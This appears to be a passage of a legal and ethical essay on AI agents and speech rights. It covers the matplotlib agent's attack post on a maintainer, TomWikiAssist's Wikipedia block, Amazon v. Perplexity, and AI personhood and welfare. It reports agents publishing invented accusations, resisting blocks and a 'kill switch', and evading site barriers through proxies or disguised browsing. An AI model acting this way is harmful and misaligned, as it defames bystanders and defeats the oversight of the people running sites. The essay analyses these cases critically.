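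The matplotlib case can't show which of these causes mattered. The operator used several models, and Shambaugh's posts don't identify the one that wrote the attack. The history of the persona file is also missing. Testing whether "Don't stand down" made a difference would require running the same model through the same rejection many times, with and without that line. The agent presumably had a similar file when it dealt with other projects, where Shambaugh knows of no attacks, so the file did not make such a post inevitable. It may only have made one more likely, and whether the agent wrote one may have depended partly on chance.

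### Whether the rule was unjust

An argument can be good even if the thing that produced it has no stake in it. But "Judge the code, not the coder" wrongly assumes that a rule about who may contribute is unjust unless it is about the quality of the contribution. Many fair rules exclude capable people. A beginners' chess tournament, for example, can turn away a grandmaster. The slogan still sounds like a principle most programmers would accept, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

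Matplotlib had labelled the task a "good first issue", meaning an easy job for a newcomer. Shambaugh had found the possible speedup and spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken. He left the code unwritten so that a beginner could learn how to contribute and perhaps stay with the project. An agent that completed the task would have saved the project no work and left a beginner without the exercise.

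Another scientific project, silx, has adopted the same reasoning. Its *Policy on generative AI* forbids using AI on tasks tagged as easy because their value is for "a human to learn by doing". Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* imagines AI agents completing actuaries' professional exams, which volunteers also run. The examiners would learn nothing about the candidate from an exam that an agent had taken, however good the answers were.

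The reasons for the general requirement of a human in the loop are different. An agent can produce a change in minutes, but a volunteer still has to read it, test it and maintain it for years. If no human understands the change, the maintainers have to do all the checking. They also want someone who can answer questions and will still be around when the code breaks. These reasons concern the work of reviewing code, and they would apply even to a maintainer who had nothing against AI.

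The agent's charge of hypocrisy fails for similar reasons. Shambaugh is a human who can explain and repair his own improvements. Comparing 25% with 36% also proves little, because a speedup's value depends on how often people run the code and whether the gain holds up on other machines. The maintainers later decided that the agent's speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth adding.

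The agent's best point is that nobody had reviewed its code when Shambaugh closed the pull request. The maintainers discovered the technical objection afterwards, so it can't have been the reason he closed it. In general, whether a human took part is only a rough guide to whether a code change is sound, since some people submit changes they barely understand and some agents submit good ones. A project that relies on this guide will sometimes refuse an improvement its users would have welcomed, and matplotlib has many users, with about 130 million downloads a month. Such mistakes do more harm as agents improve. Shambaugh told the agent that the project's policies would change as AI became more capable and reliable.

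The agent could also have complained, with some justification, that the rule was hard to find. An older version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* asked people who used AI to make sure they understood their changes and could explain them. It said that "any contributions are welcome" and described the beginners' tasks only as particularly suited to newcomers. A stricter version also told people not to post a model's output as comments, but still said nothing specific about agents.

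By February 23, 2026, Matplotlib's policy strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Golin (2026) quoted the policy that day when proposing that another open-source project adopt it. Matplotlib may have added the ban before the incident or in the two weeks after it. The current guide explicitly bars agents from interacting directly with the project and says Matplotlib will close AI-generated pull requests for beginners' tasks.

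If the ban came later, the agent had a fair complaint about notice, though even the versions without the ban would have given it reason to ask before submitting. But a rule can be badly publicised or too broad without anyone having adopted it out of fear or prejudice, so none of this supports the agent's accusation. The agent could have made the better argument, that matplotlib's users lose when the project turns away sound code, without mentioning Shambaugh's character.

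Shambaugh did ask AI agents not to comment on the project's AI policy, saying that their unsolicited advocacy did not help the discussion. This request looks more like silencing a viewpoint than closing a pull request does. But people could still make the same case, and many did. A volunteer project also has a good reason to limit participants who can write a thousand words in a few minutes and keep doing so indefinitely.

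### What the operator could claim

No government tried to suppress the agent's post, and matplotlib is a private project, so the operator had no First Amendment claim. The First Amendment would become relevant if Shambaugh sued, or if a state punished people for letting agents publish attacks like this one. The operator could then try to defend the post as their own speech, as something they published through a tool, or as something the public had a right to read.

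Authorship is the least promising of these. The operator says they neither ordered the post nor read it before it was published, and they do not know why the agent wrote it. On Salib's account of AI output, a person can make a model's words their own by adopting them, but the operator's remark to the agent, "you should act more professional", is closer to a reprimand than an endorsement. The operator has a better claim to the blog as a whole, because they told the agent to keep one and chose its subject. Their case is therefore somewhat stronger than that of the novelist, whose instruction to "promote my book" didn't mention publishing anything. But telling the agent to write about its dealings on GitHub didn't include telling it to say that Scott Shambaugh is insecure.

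Open-source projects have begun to set their own rules on authorship. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a widely used programming tool, states that the human contributor is "always the author" and fully accountable, whatever tools they used. A project can reasonably make this a condition of taking part. But the rule assigns authorship in order to assign responsibility, and a court would not have to conclude from it that the operator had expressed anything. The operator in this case wanted neither authorship nor responsibility. To claim the post as protected speech, they would have to withdraw their denial of authorship, which is their best excuse.

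The right to publish through a tool is a better fit for what the operator did. They set up a website, gave an agent accounts and asked it to write regularly. If a state banned people from running blogs this way, the operator could argue, as Volokh, Lemley and Henderson do for AI programs generally, that the ban took away a means of expression. That argument would protect the blogging but would not excuse everything on the blog, just as a newspaper with a right to own a printing press can still lose a libel case. The operator had also given up most of the control that makes a tool an extension of its user, since they had told the agent not to ask them what to say.

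Throughout the six days after the attack, the operator could have required approval before each post, edited the persona file, deleted the accusation or switched the agent off, none of which an employer can do so easily with an employee. The agent was therefore wrong when it later argued that an operator can do little to correct it beyond adding a note to its instructions.

Readers had a more genuine interest in what the agent wrote. Programmers are arguing about whether projects should accept code from agents, and an agent's complaint might teach them something, at least about agents. Shambaugh seems to have recognised this, because he asked GitHub not to delete the account so that the public would have a record of the incident. But he noticed that commenters generally sided with the agent when they had followed a link straight to its blog, and less often when they had read his account or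 the full discussion on GitHub. Readers' interest was in hearing the argument over the policy, and the agent's invented details about one maintainer did not serve that interest.

The damage can also spread beyond the original readers. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article. Shambaugh worries that an employer might ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version of events. An operator who invoked readers' interests would have to explain how those readers benefit.

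If Shambaugh sued for defamation, much of the post would probably count as opinion. Under *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a statement on a matter of public concern must be provably false before a court can hold a media defendant liable for it, and a claim that someone is insecure can't really be proved false. The charge of prejudice is probably safe too, since the post said it was based on the closed pull request, which readers could judge for themselves. Shambaugh would have a stronger case over the details he says the agent hallucinated, provided they were factual claims that hurt his reputation. He would still have to prove fault. A court might treat him as a public figure in open-source software or as a private person, who usually needs to show only negligence. The operator's own account would help him more if he were a private person. "You respond, dont ask me" is close to an admission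 that the operator chose not to check, and the operator left the post up after hearing that people objected.

Shambaugh would first have to find out whom to sue. American courts protect anonymous speech, and many require a plaintiff to produce some evidence of defamation before ordering a website to identify an anonymous poster. The operator might benefit from this rule even while denying that they wrote the post, because a court could hardly decide who wrote it before learning who was involved. The operator has a much simpler claim to anonymity for the later account of the experiment, which they apparently wrote themselves.

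## Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist and the right of sites to exclude agents

About a month after an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh for shutting it out of matplotlib, another agent, TomWikiAssist, complained publicly about the volunteers who had blocked it from Wikipedia. It accepted that they could block it and objected mainly to how they had questioned it.

### The articles, the block and the complaint

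The agent, Tom, used the account TomWikiAssist. Like the matplotlib agent, it ran on OpenClaw, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. It began editing in the first week of March 2026 and created articles on topics including Constitutional AI (a way of training a model with written principles) and Long Bets (a website for wagers on long-term predictions). The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the Long Bets article a competent summary. Volunteers check every new article, and on March 6 they flagged the agent's writing as AI-generated.

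The agent soon added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent ran the account and took responsibility for the accuracy of its work. An editor then posted a "kill switch", a string of characters meant to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. The volunteer Ilyas Lebleu blocked the account under the rule against unregistered bots, according to ForkLog.

Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct. Some days later Lebleu asked there what the agent had been for. It answered at length and named a man as its operator. Another editor tried the kill switch again, but this time it didn't work.

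The agent responded with a formal complaint on its talk page. It accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassment for using the kill switch. It also argued that asking for its operator's identity amounted to a personal attack on him. The block kept it off the noticeboard where editors file such complaints, so it asked someone uninvolved to file one. Wikipedia then revoked its access to the talk page as well.

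Tom then wrote on its own blog that it had not applied for approval and that the block was "Fair", but it objected to editors asking whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia. It called this "not a policy question" but "a question about agency", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its complaint that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its subjects. The agent also posted on Moltbook to warn other agents about the kill switch. Moltbook is a forum that opened in January 2026 and now belongs to Meta. Only agents are supposed to post there, but people may read it.

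The blog is an unreliable record. The agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but the account was less than a week old. It also left out its complaint against the editors.

### What Bryan Jacobs directed

Tom's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent. Accounts of his role differ. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) describes an agent that researched and wrote articles autonomously, while Gizmodo concludes that the agent was "performing personhood at the behest of its owner".

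Jacobs sent the agent to Wikipedia. He told 404 Media that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing there and that he thought the agent could add it. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, so he seems to have let the agent choose its subjects. That agrees with the agent's blog, which adds that no human approved the edits.

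He may have been more involved in the blog posts, since he said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent wrote the posts on its own initiative, but it doesn't show that he told it what to argue.

None of these accounts suggests that Jacobs asked for the complaint against the editors. But the editor it accused found evidence in the agent's GitHub code history that Jacobs had changed the code between the two uses of the kill switch. If that is right, Jacobs probably knew that editors were trying to stop his agent and helped it keep going.

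Jacobs later called the ban an "overreaction". Much like the agent, he objected to the kill switch and the search for the operator. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he also thought Wikipedia's editors were burying their heads in the sand. Salib argues that a person can make a model's words their own by adopting them. If so, Jacobs has a better claim to the blog's argument than to the encyclopedia articles.

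### The rules on bots and generated text

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002. Its bot policy requires a bot to be harmless and useful, to have approval, to use a separate account and to have an operator who runs it responsibly. The operator applies to the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers who supervise bots, and describes what the bot will do. The policy covers automated editing at any speed, so Tom needed approval even if it edited no faster than a person.

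This process suits a program with one predictable job, such as repairing broken links. An agent told to write about whatever it finds interesting is harder to approve, because its operator can't tell the group what the agent will do.

The policy also justified the questioning that the agent complained about, because the editors needed to know whether a person had told it to edit, who was operating it and how closely. The second use of the kill switch is harder to defend, because the account could no longer edit articles and the agent was answering an editor's question. But if anyone had a grievance there, it was Jacobs, whose software somebody was trying to disable.

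Tom had also broken a guideline, in force since November 24, 2025, against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). On March 20, 2026, two weeks after the volunteers flagged Tom's work, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

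The new rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help with translation.

### Why "censorship" is a weak legal claim

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, is private and leaves editorial rules to volunteers, so neither Tom nor Jacobs had a First Amendment claim against the block. Moltbook also bars people from posting, and it would be strange to say that this violates their constitutional rights.

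Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, the First Amendment may protect Wikipedia's choice of what to carry. Wikipedia's case looks even stronger than that of Facebook's News Feed, because its editors judge every article against written standards of neutrality and sourcing, and all readers see the same text. A state that ordered Wikipedia to accept agents' articles would be altering the content of a publication.

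The stated reason for the March 20 rule is that generated text often violates Wikipedia's content policies, which connects the exclusion to the encyclopedia's content. A court would probably find that connection close enough, even if the state replied that Wikipedia was excluding a kind of author and not a message.

A claim of censorship would be serious if a government official pressed Wikipedia to delete articles by agents on a subject such as a failed public project. Wikipedia could then assert its own rights, regardless of who or what wrote the articles.

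### Whether to refuse a good edit

Wikipedia can be within its rights and still be wrong to reject an accurate article. The agent said its edits were accurate and cited, and readers looking up Long Bets don't benefit from having no article about it. Wikipedia has since redirected the Long Bets page. Wikipedia also can't justify the rejection, as matplotlib's maintainers could, by saying it was saving the task for beginners.

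Wikipedia's better reasons for the block concern accountability, volume and reviewers' time. The agent promised to take responsibility for its work, and it could answer questions and correct mistakes. But a human editor who keeps inserting false claims loses a reputation built over years, while an agent's operator can avoid that loss by switching to a new agent. The naming of Jacobs shows how hard it can be to hold someone accountable. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity, but The Wikipedian asks whether any human was responsible for naming Jacobs, and whether it would matter if the name was wrong.

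Tom wrote that it had been "editing at scale", but The Wikipedian found that it edited at a human pace, so the volume of its edits is a weak objection to Tom in particular. Volume is a much stronger objection to a rule that would have allowed Tom, because the same rule would allow everyone else's agents, and one person can run many.

As at matplotlib, somebody also has to check the work. A clumsy hoax is quick to reject, but a fluent article with twenty footnotes may contain one claim that its source doesn't support, and a volunteer has to open the sources to find it. Wikipedia can't accept only the good edits without checking them all. That is a sound reason for a general rule, though it depends on how often agents make mistakes. The argument would be much weaker if their articles became more reliable than those of human newcomers, or if other software could check the footnotes well.

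A general rule is also hard to enforce fairly. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that detection is still unreliable and that some people's writing resembles a model's. The rule therefore works best against agents that disclose they are AI, as Tom did. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

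### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A shopping agent gives a site's owner less reason to worry about content, because it places orders and doesn't publish anything. Amazon still wants to keep shopping agents it hasn't agreed to out of its store.

The AI company Perplexity released a web browser, Comet, in 2025. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon for a user. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Comet didn't indicate to Amazon when an agent was doing the browsing. In its complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly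 disguised the agent in response.

Amazon sued Perplexity AI on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful.

Perplexity holds that an agent has its user's permissions. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, argued that agents acting for users should be treated the same as those users, according to Parameter. On this view, a customer who may shop at Amazon could send the Assistant instead. Amazon answers that the agent also needs Amazon's permission. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's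 decision "about whether or not to participate". She compared them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants.

Neither principle works in every case. If a gym member sends a friend in their place, the gym can refuse the friend, so permission doesn't always transfer. But a blind customer shouldn't need Amazon's consent to use software that reads its pages aloud. An agent that compares prices and completes a purchase falls between the friend and the screen reader.

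The courts have not settled this question. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon had to authorise access even where the customer had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended her order eight days later, before it took effect, and set it aside on August 4.

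Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the appeals court that federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that "whoever" means a person or a company. Smith called Perplexity's Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, Smith wrote, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

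Perplexity won, but not on its theory of permissions. The court didn't decide whether a customer's consent is enough, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and showed Muse's users a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. No court seems to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December.

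Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is more about access than speech. The Ninth Circuit decided it without ruling on the First Amendment, and ordering batteries expresses very little. The speech interests at stake are mainly those of other people who use automated tools. In a brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking laws would deter journalists and researchers from gathering information in the public interest.

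Perplexity's theory that an agent has its user's permissions would not have helped Tom, because Tom's user, Jacobs, had no permission to run an unapproved bot. Amazon's motives deserve more suspicion than Wikipedia's because Amazon is developing its own shopping agents.

### Other ways to moderate agents

A site can ban agents, make them register, label their output, limit how much they post or require a named person to be responsible for them. Each measure also affects people who need an agent's help to take part. For example, a retired engineer who knows a great deal about bridges but has a severe tremor might dictate a few notes for her agent to turn into paragraphs and post.

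A ban saves reviewers the most work but disadvantages the engineer the most. Wikipedia's exceptions would let her use a model to polish an article she had written, but not to write one from her notes. A ban can also hurt people who use no AI, if reviewers mistake their style for a model's.

Registration lets a site examine an agent before it does harm. But it would require the engineer to describe in advance a task that changes from day to day, and then wait for approval. This would be easier for a company with staff to fill in forms.

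Labels take little effort to add, and they help readers and reviewers decide how much checking a text needs. (Laws that require labels raise further questions because they compel speech.) A label may reveal that the engineer needs help, which she might prefer to keep private, and may lead readers to discount what she knows. Labels also make agents easy to block. Amazon could have used one to keep the Assistant out, and Tom lost its account soon after admitting it was an agent. To get honest labels, a site has to give agents' operators some reason to use them.

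A limit of a few posts a day would hardly affect the engineer, and it would protect reviewers from a flood of posts. It would do nothing about a single false accusation, and an operator could get around it by opening more accounts.

Requiring a responsible human addresses accountability most directly. If the readers' forum had had such a rule, the reviewer in the novelist's case would have known whom to complain to. But the rule reduces anonymity, which matters a great deal to an employee exposing a dangerous bridge. A site can preserve some anonymity by accepting a pseudonym, as long as the person behind it can receive complaints and lose their own account. Even on Moltbook, an agent's human owner is supposed to claim it with a public post on X.

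For most discussion sites, requiring a responsible human and setting a low posting limit seems better than a ban, because it would keep the engineer and discourage the worst operators. Wikipedia has a harder choice, since volunteers need a long time to find even a few fluent errors a day. Its editors could reasonably decide that they don't yet have the time to check agents' work, provided they reconsider as agents improve.

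## Corporations, animals and Thaler's machine: could an agent hold a speech interest of its own

TomWikiAssist wrote as though Wikipedia's editors had wronged the agent itself, not just the man who ran it. This raises a legal question, whether an agent can hold a right to speak, and a moral one, whether silencing an agent harms it. The answers can differ. Corporations have free speech rights although nobody thinks they feel anything, and no American court has recognised free speech rights for monkeys, which can suffer.

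### Why corporations have speech rights

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), a bank wanted to spend money opposing an income tax proposal on the Massachusetts ballot. State law forbade it because the proposal did not materially affect the bank's business. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Justice Powell asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether corporations have the same rights as people. He wrote that the capacity of speech to inform the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source".

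During the 2008 primaries, the nonprofit corporation in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) wanted to offer cable viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton. The Court held that Congress could not restrict political speech merely because the speaker was a corporation. It repeated Powell's argument about the value of the speech, but it also described corporations as associations of citizens. In dissent, Justice Stevens objected that corporations "have no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires".

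The Court has never quite chosen between the two reasons. In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Barrett preferred the one about people, writing that corporations have First Amendment rights because they are "composed of human beings with First Amendment rights". A 2020 decision supports her. The Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if affiliated with American groups that do, which is hard to explain if all that matters is what listeners might learn. But the bank in *Bellotti* was hardly a group of citizens who shared an opinion about income tax, and the Court was not persuaded by the objection that some shareholders might disagree with the managers.

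Neither reason for protecting corporate speech gives an AI agent a right of its own. If corporations have rights because of the people in them, an agent has no such people. Its operator and developer are outside it and already have their own rights. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes this argument, saying that a corporation is a vehicle for human decisions and a swarm of autonomous agents is not. If the reason is the value of the speech, a court can protect an agent's post for the sake of its readers without deciding whether the agent has rights.

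A company run by an agent would be a harder case. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that state laws against AI personhood do not address whether something that isn't a person may run a corporation. Suppose the novelist formed a company, let the agent manage it and had the company publish the agent's posts. Powell's argument would protect the posts as readily as the bank's advertisements. A judge who followed Barrett would ask whether any human had decided to say anything. Even if the company won, the right would belong to it, or to the novelist as its owner, and not to the agent.

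### The right to listen to captive macaques

In August 2024 the animal rights group PETA asked the National Institute of Mental Health, a US government agency, for a live video and audio feed of the rhesus macaques in one of its laboratories, and later sued for it. PETA's *NIH, NIMH Sued to Allow Audio-Visual Feed From Inside Federal Monkey Lab* sets out the theory that people have a right to listen to willing speakers, even speakers with no right to speak, and that animals are "undoubtedly willing". This applies to monkeys the argument that won *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, where the speakers were foreign propagandists.

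Judge Paula Xinis dismissed the case on February 13, 2026. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Right to Force Government to Provide Live Feed* (2026), she wrote that PETA had no authority for the "extraordinary proposition" that the macaques' sounds and movements were protected speech. The cases PETA cited were about receiving human speech. She added that even if the macaques were willing to convey something, PETA lacked the concrete and specific connection to them that *Murthy v. Missouri* requires.

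Judge Xinis's ruling on PETA's monkey speech claim is narrower than the Knight essay suggests. The essay cites it as holding that the right to listen does not extend to non-human speakers. Simpson explains in *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails* that Xinis dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, partly because the government was immune from the suit. She also said only that PETA's interest was insufficient "as pleaded". Still, a judge who doubted that agents' posts are speech could find plenty of support in her opinion.

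PETA wanted the government to create a channel that didn't exist, whereas a reader who challenges a ban on agents' posts wants it to leave an existing one alone, and courts take that kind of complaint much more seriously. An agent also writes sentences that people understand, so its readers have more to lose than PETA did. But the macaques have a better case than an agent for having something to lose as speakers, because there is excellent evidence that monkeys feel fear and pain, and nothing comparable for agents. The macaques' suffering did not help PETA, since a listener's right does not depend on how the speaker feels.

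Courts have also refused rights to animals on the ground that animals cannot bear legal duties, and the Knight essay extends this reasoning to machines. The argument is incomplete, since newborns have rights and no duties. Still, bearing legal duties is a real problem for agents, which can follow rules much better than a macaque can but have no money to pay damages if they break one.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

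The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register copyright in a picture it had made, naming the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Patricia Millett looked at how the Copyright Act uses the word "author". Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of the author's rights pass to a widow or children, and an owner needs a signature to transfer it. Joint authors must intend to combine their work, but machines, Millett wrote, "lack minds and do not intend anything". She said that none of these features is essential on its own. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that had copyright protection even though the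 law did not let them own the copyright. But she concluded from the Act as a whole that an author must be human.

Thaler pointed out that corporations can be authors. Millett replied that under the Act an employer is only "considered the author" of what an employee makes, so the corporation acquires a right that began with a human being. Barrett explains corporate speech rights in much the same way. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The denial does not mean that the Court agreed with Millett.

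The Knight essay argues that if copyright can promote progress while recognising only human authors, the First Amendment can surely protect only human speakers. Two differences weaken the comparison. First, Millett interpreted a statute and expressly left the Constitution aside. Second, Congress offers copyright to encourage people to create things, and Millett observed that machines don't respond to economic incentives, so the public loses little if a machine can't hold a copyright. The First Amendment guards against censorship, which can keep the public ignorant whether or not a banned text's author responds to incentives.

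Thaler eventually argued that he was the author himself because he had built and directed the machine. The courts would not consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously and had not claimed authorship there. The matplotlib agent's operator, having denied any part in the post about Scott Shambaugh, would face the same difficulty in claiming it as their own speech.

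People can own the copyright in work they make with AI's help, and Millett stressed that her ruling did not prevent this. According to the Knight essay, the Copyright Office asks how much a person contributed creatively and how predictably the result followed from that contribution. The novelist who typed "promote my book" would do badly on both tests.

Millett also acknowledged that people might one day build machines that do respond to incentives, and mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek*. She thought Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such machines when they arrive.

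### State laws against AI personhood

Some state legislatures have already passed laws against AI personhood. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* bars granting personhood in Idaho to artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects, but protects the status of corporations that Idaho already recognised. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, the weather and other listed things. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. North Dakota is the fourth state with such a law, according to AI Frontiers.

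Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports. The bill does not seem to have become law; Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after April 21.

These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. The laws have almost no bearing on the First Amendment. A state cannot narrow the federal Constitution by redefining a word, so if the First Amendment did give agents a right, Tennessee could not take it away. The laws also don't affect any right that readers have.

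The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently, while Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal a statute. The objection applies better to the recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, which declare AI systems to be non-sentient, because a legislature can decide who may own property but not what has feelings. AI Frontiers quotes the Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, as saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". He is right, but a donkey can still be mistreated, and states have laws against cruelty to animals that don't depend on treating them as people.

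### What a speaker's interest consists of

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), distinguishes the interests of participants, audiences and bystanders. Participants want to be able to bring something to the attention of a wide audience, perhaps to change a law, sell a product or clear their name. Audiences want good conditions for forming their own beliefs, including access to information and some protection from deception. Bystanders have to put up with side effects, such as noise and blocked streets, and with whatever the audience goes on to do.

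In the matplotlib incident, the programmers who read the agent's post were its audience. Shambaugh had a bystander's interest, since he was harmed by a campaign he had not joined. It is much less clear that the agent was a participant in Scanlon's sense. Scanlon holds that people care about reaching an audience because it serves some purpose of theirs. So the agent would have a participant's interest only if its words served something that mattered to it. Producing words isn't enough, since an office printer does that and has no interest in free speech.

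Some arguments for protecting machine speech do not establish that the machine has a speech interest of its own. Higby (2021), in *Navigating the Speech Rights of Autonomous Robots*, finds little in free speech theory that rules out non-human speakers. One of her examples is Alexander Meiklejohn's view that democracy does not need everyone to speak, only that "everything worth saying shall be said". That view concerns the audience's interest, so it could justify letting people read an agent's post. But if a person had already made the same point, it would give the agent no grounds to complain of being shut out. Higby concludes that AI speech should not have the same protection as human speech.

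### Experience, or aims of its own

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe two ways an AI system might matter morally for its own sake. It might be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, or it might have what they call robust agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals using something like beliefs, desires and reflection. They argue that there is a realistic chance that some systems will have at least one of these before long, though they do not argue that any existing system does, and that AI companies should start assessing their models for the relevant features.

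In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that some agents built on language models already have beliefs and desires, and that on several leading theories of wellbeing this is enough for things to go well or badly for them. They care about the role a desire plays in producing behaviour. One could object that these agents' desires are often just sentences in a file that the model reads before it acts, but such sentences can play a considerable role, as the matplotlib agent's persona file suggests.

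Even if one of these arguments succeeds, an agent may have no interest in speaking. A conscious system that enjoyed solving puzzles might lose nothing if nobody let it write a blog. To have a speech interest through experience, an agent would have to find silence unpleasant or have to speak to get something it needs, such as relief from distress. To have one through its aims, it would need a lasting aim of its own that an audience could help it achieve.

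The matplotlib agent does poorly on the second test. It dropped its campaign for "AI contributor rights" within about a day, and its operator could change both its model and its persona file. If the operator had deleted "Don't stand down" from that file and the agent had become meek, it is hard to say whose aim the deletion would have frustrated, because the model would have been the same and the character would no longer have had that aim.

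A stronger candidate would return to the same aim for months, under different instructions, and give up other goals to be heard. It would not matter much that a developer had trained the aim into it, since people get many of their own aims from their parents.

### What an agent's own word is worth

Because models imitate human writing, the matplotlib agent's complaint was poor evidence of a grievance. Such statements easily mislead. Higby opens her article with a 2020 *Guardian* column by GPT-3, an early language model, which included the lines "I am a robot. A thinking robot." The newspaper had told the model to argue that people have nothing to fear from AI and had supplied an opening that began "I am not a human". Its editors then assembled the column from eight drafts.

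In the same column, GPT-3 wrote that its brain was not a "feeling brain", which is equally weak evidence that it felt nothing. Developers now train models how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it wants anything may show only what its developer wanted it to write.

Such statements could in principle become useful. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, then testing whether the accuracy carries over to other questions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a concept, added it while the model was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions,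 Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

That success rate is low, and it doesn't show whether the model feels anything. But the conversation contained no clue to the concept, so the model could not have got the answer by imitating what people usually say. Some of a model's reports therefore depend on what is going on inside it. If a model's stated wish to publish matched an internal state that researchers had identified independently, and the model kept expressing that wish when the questions were neutral or even discouraging, that would be evidence of a preference.

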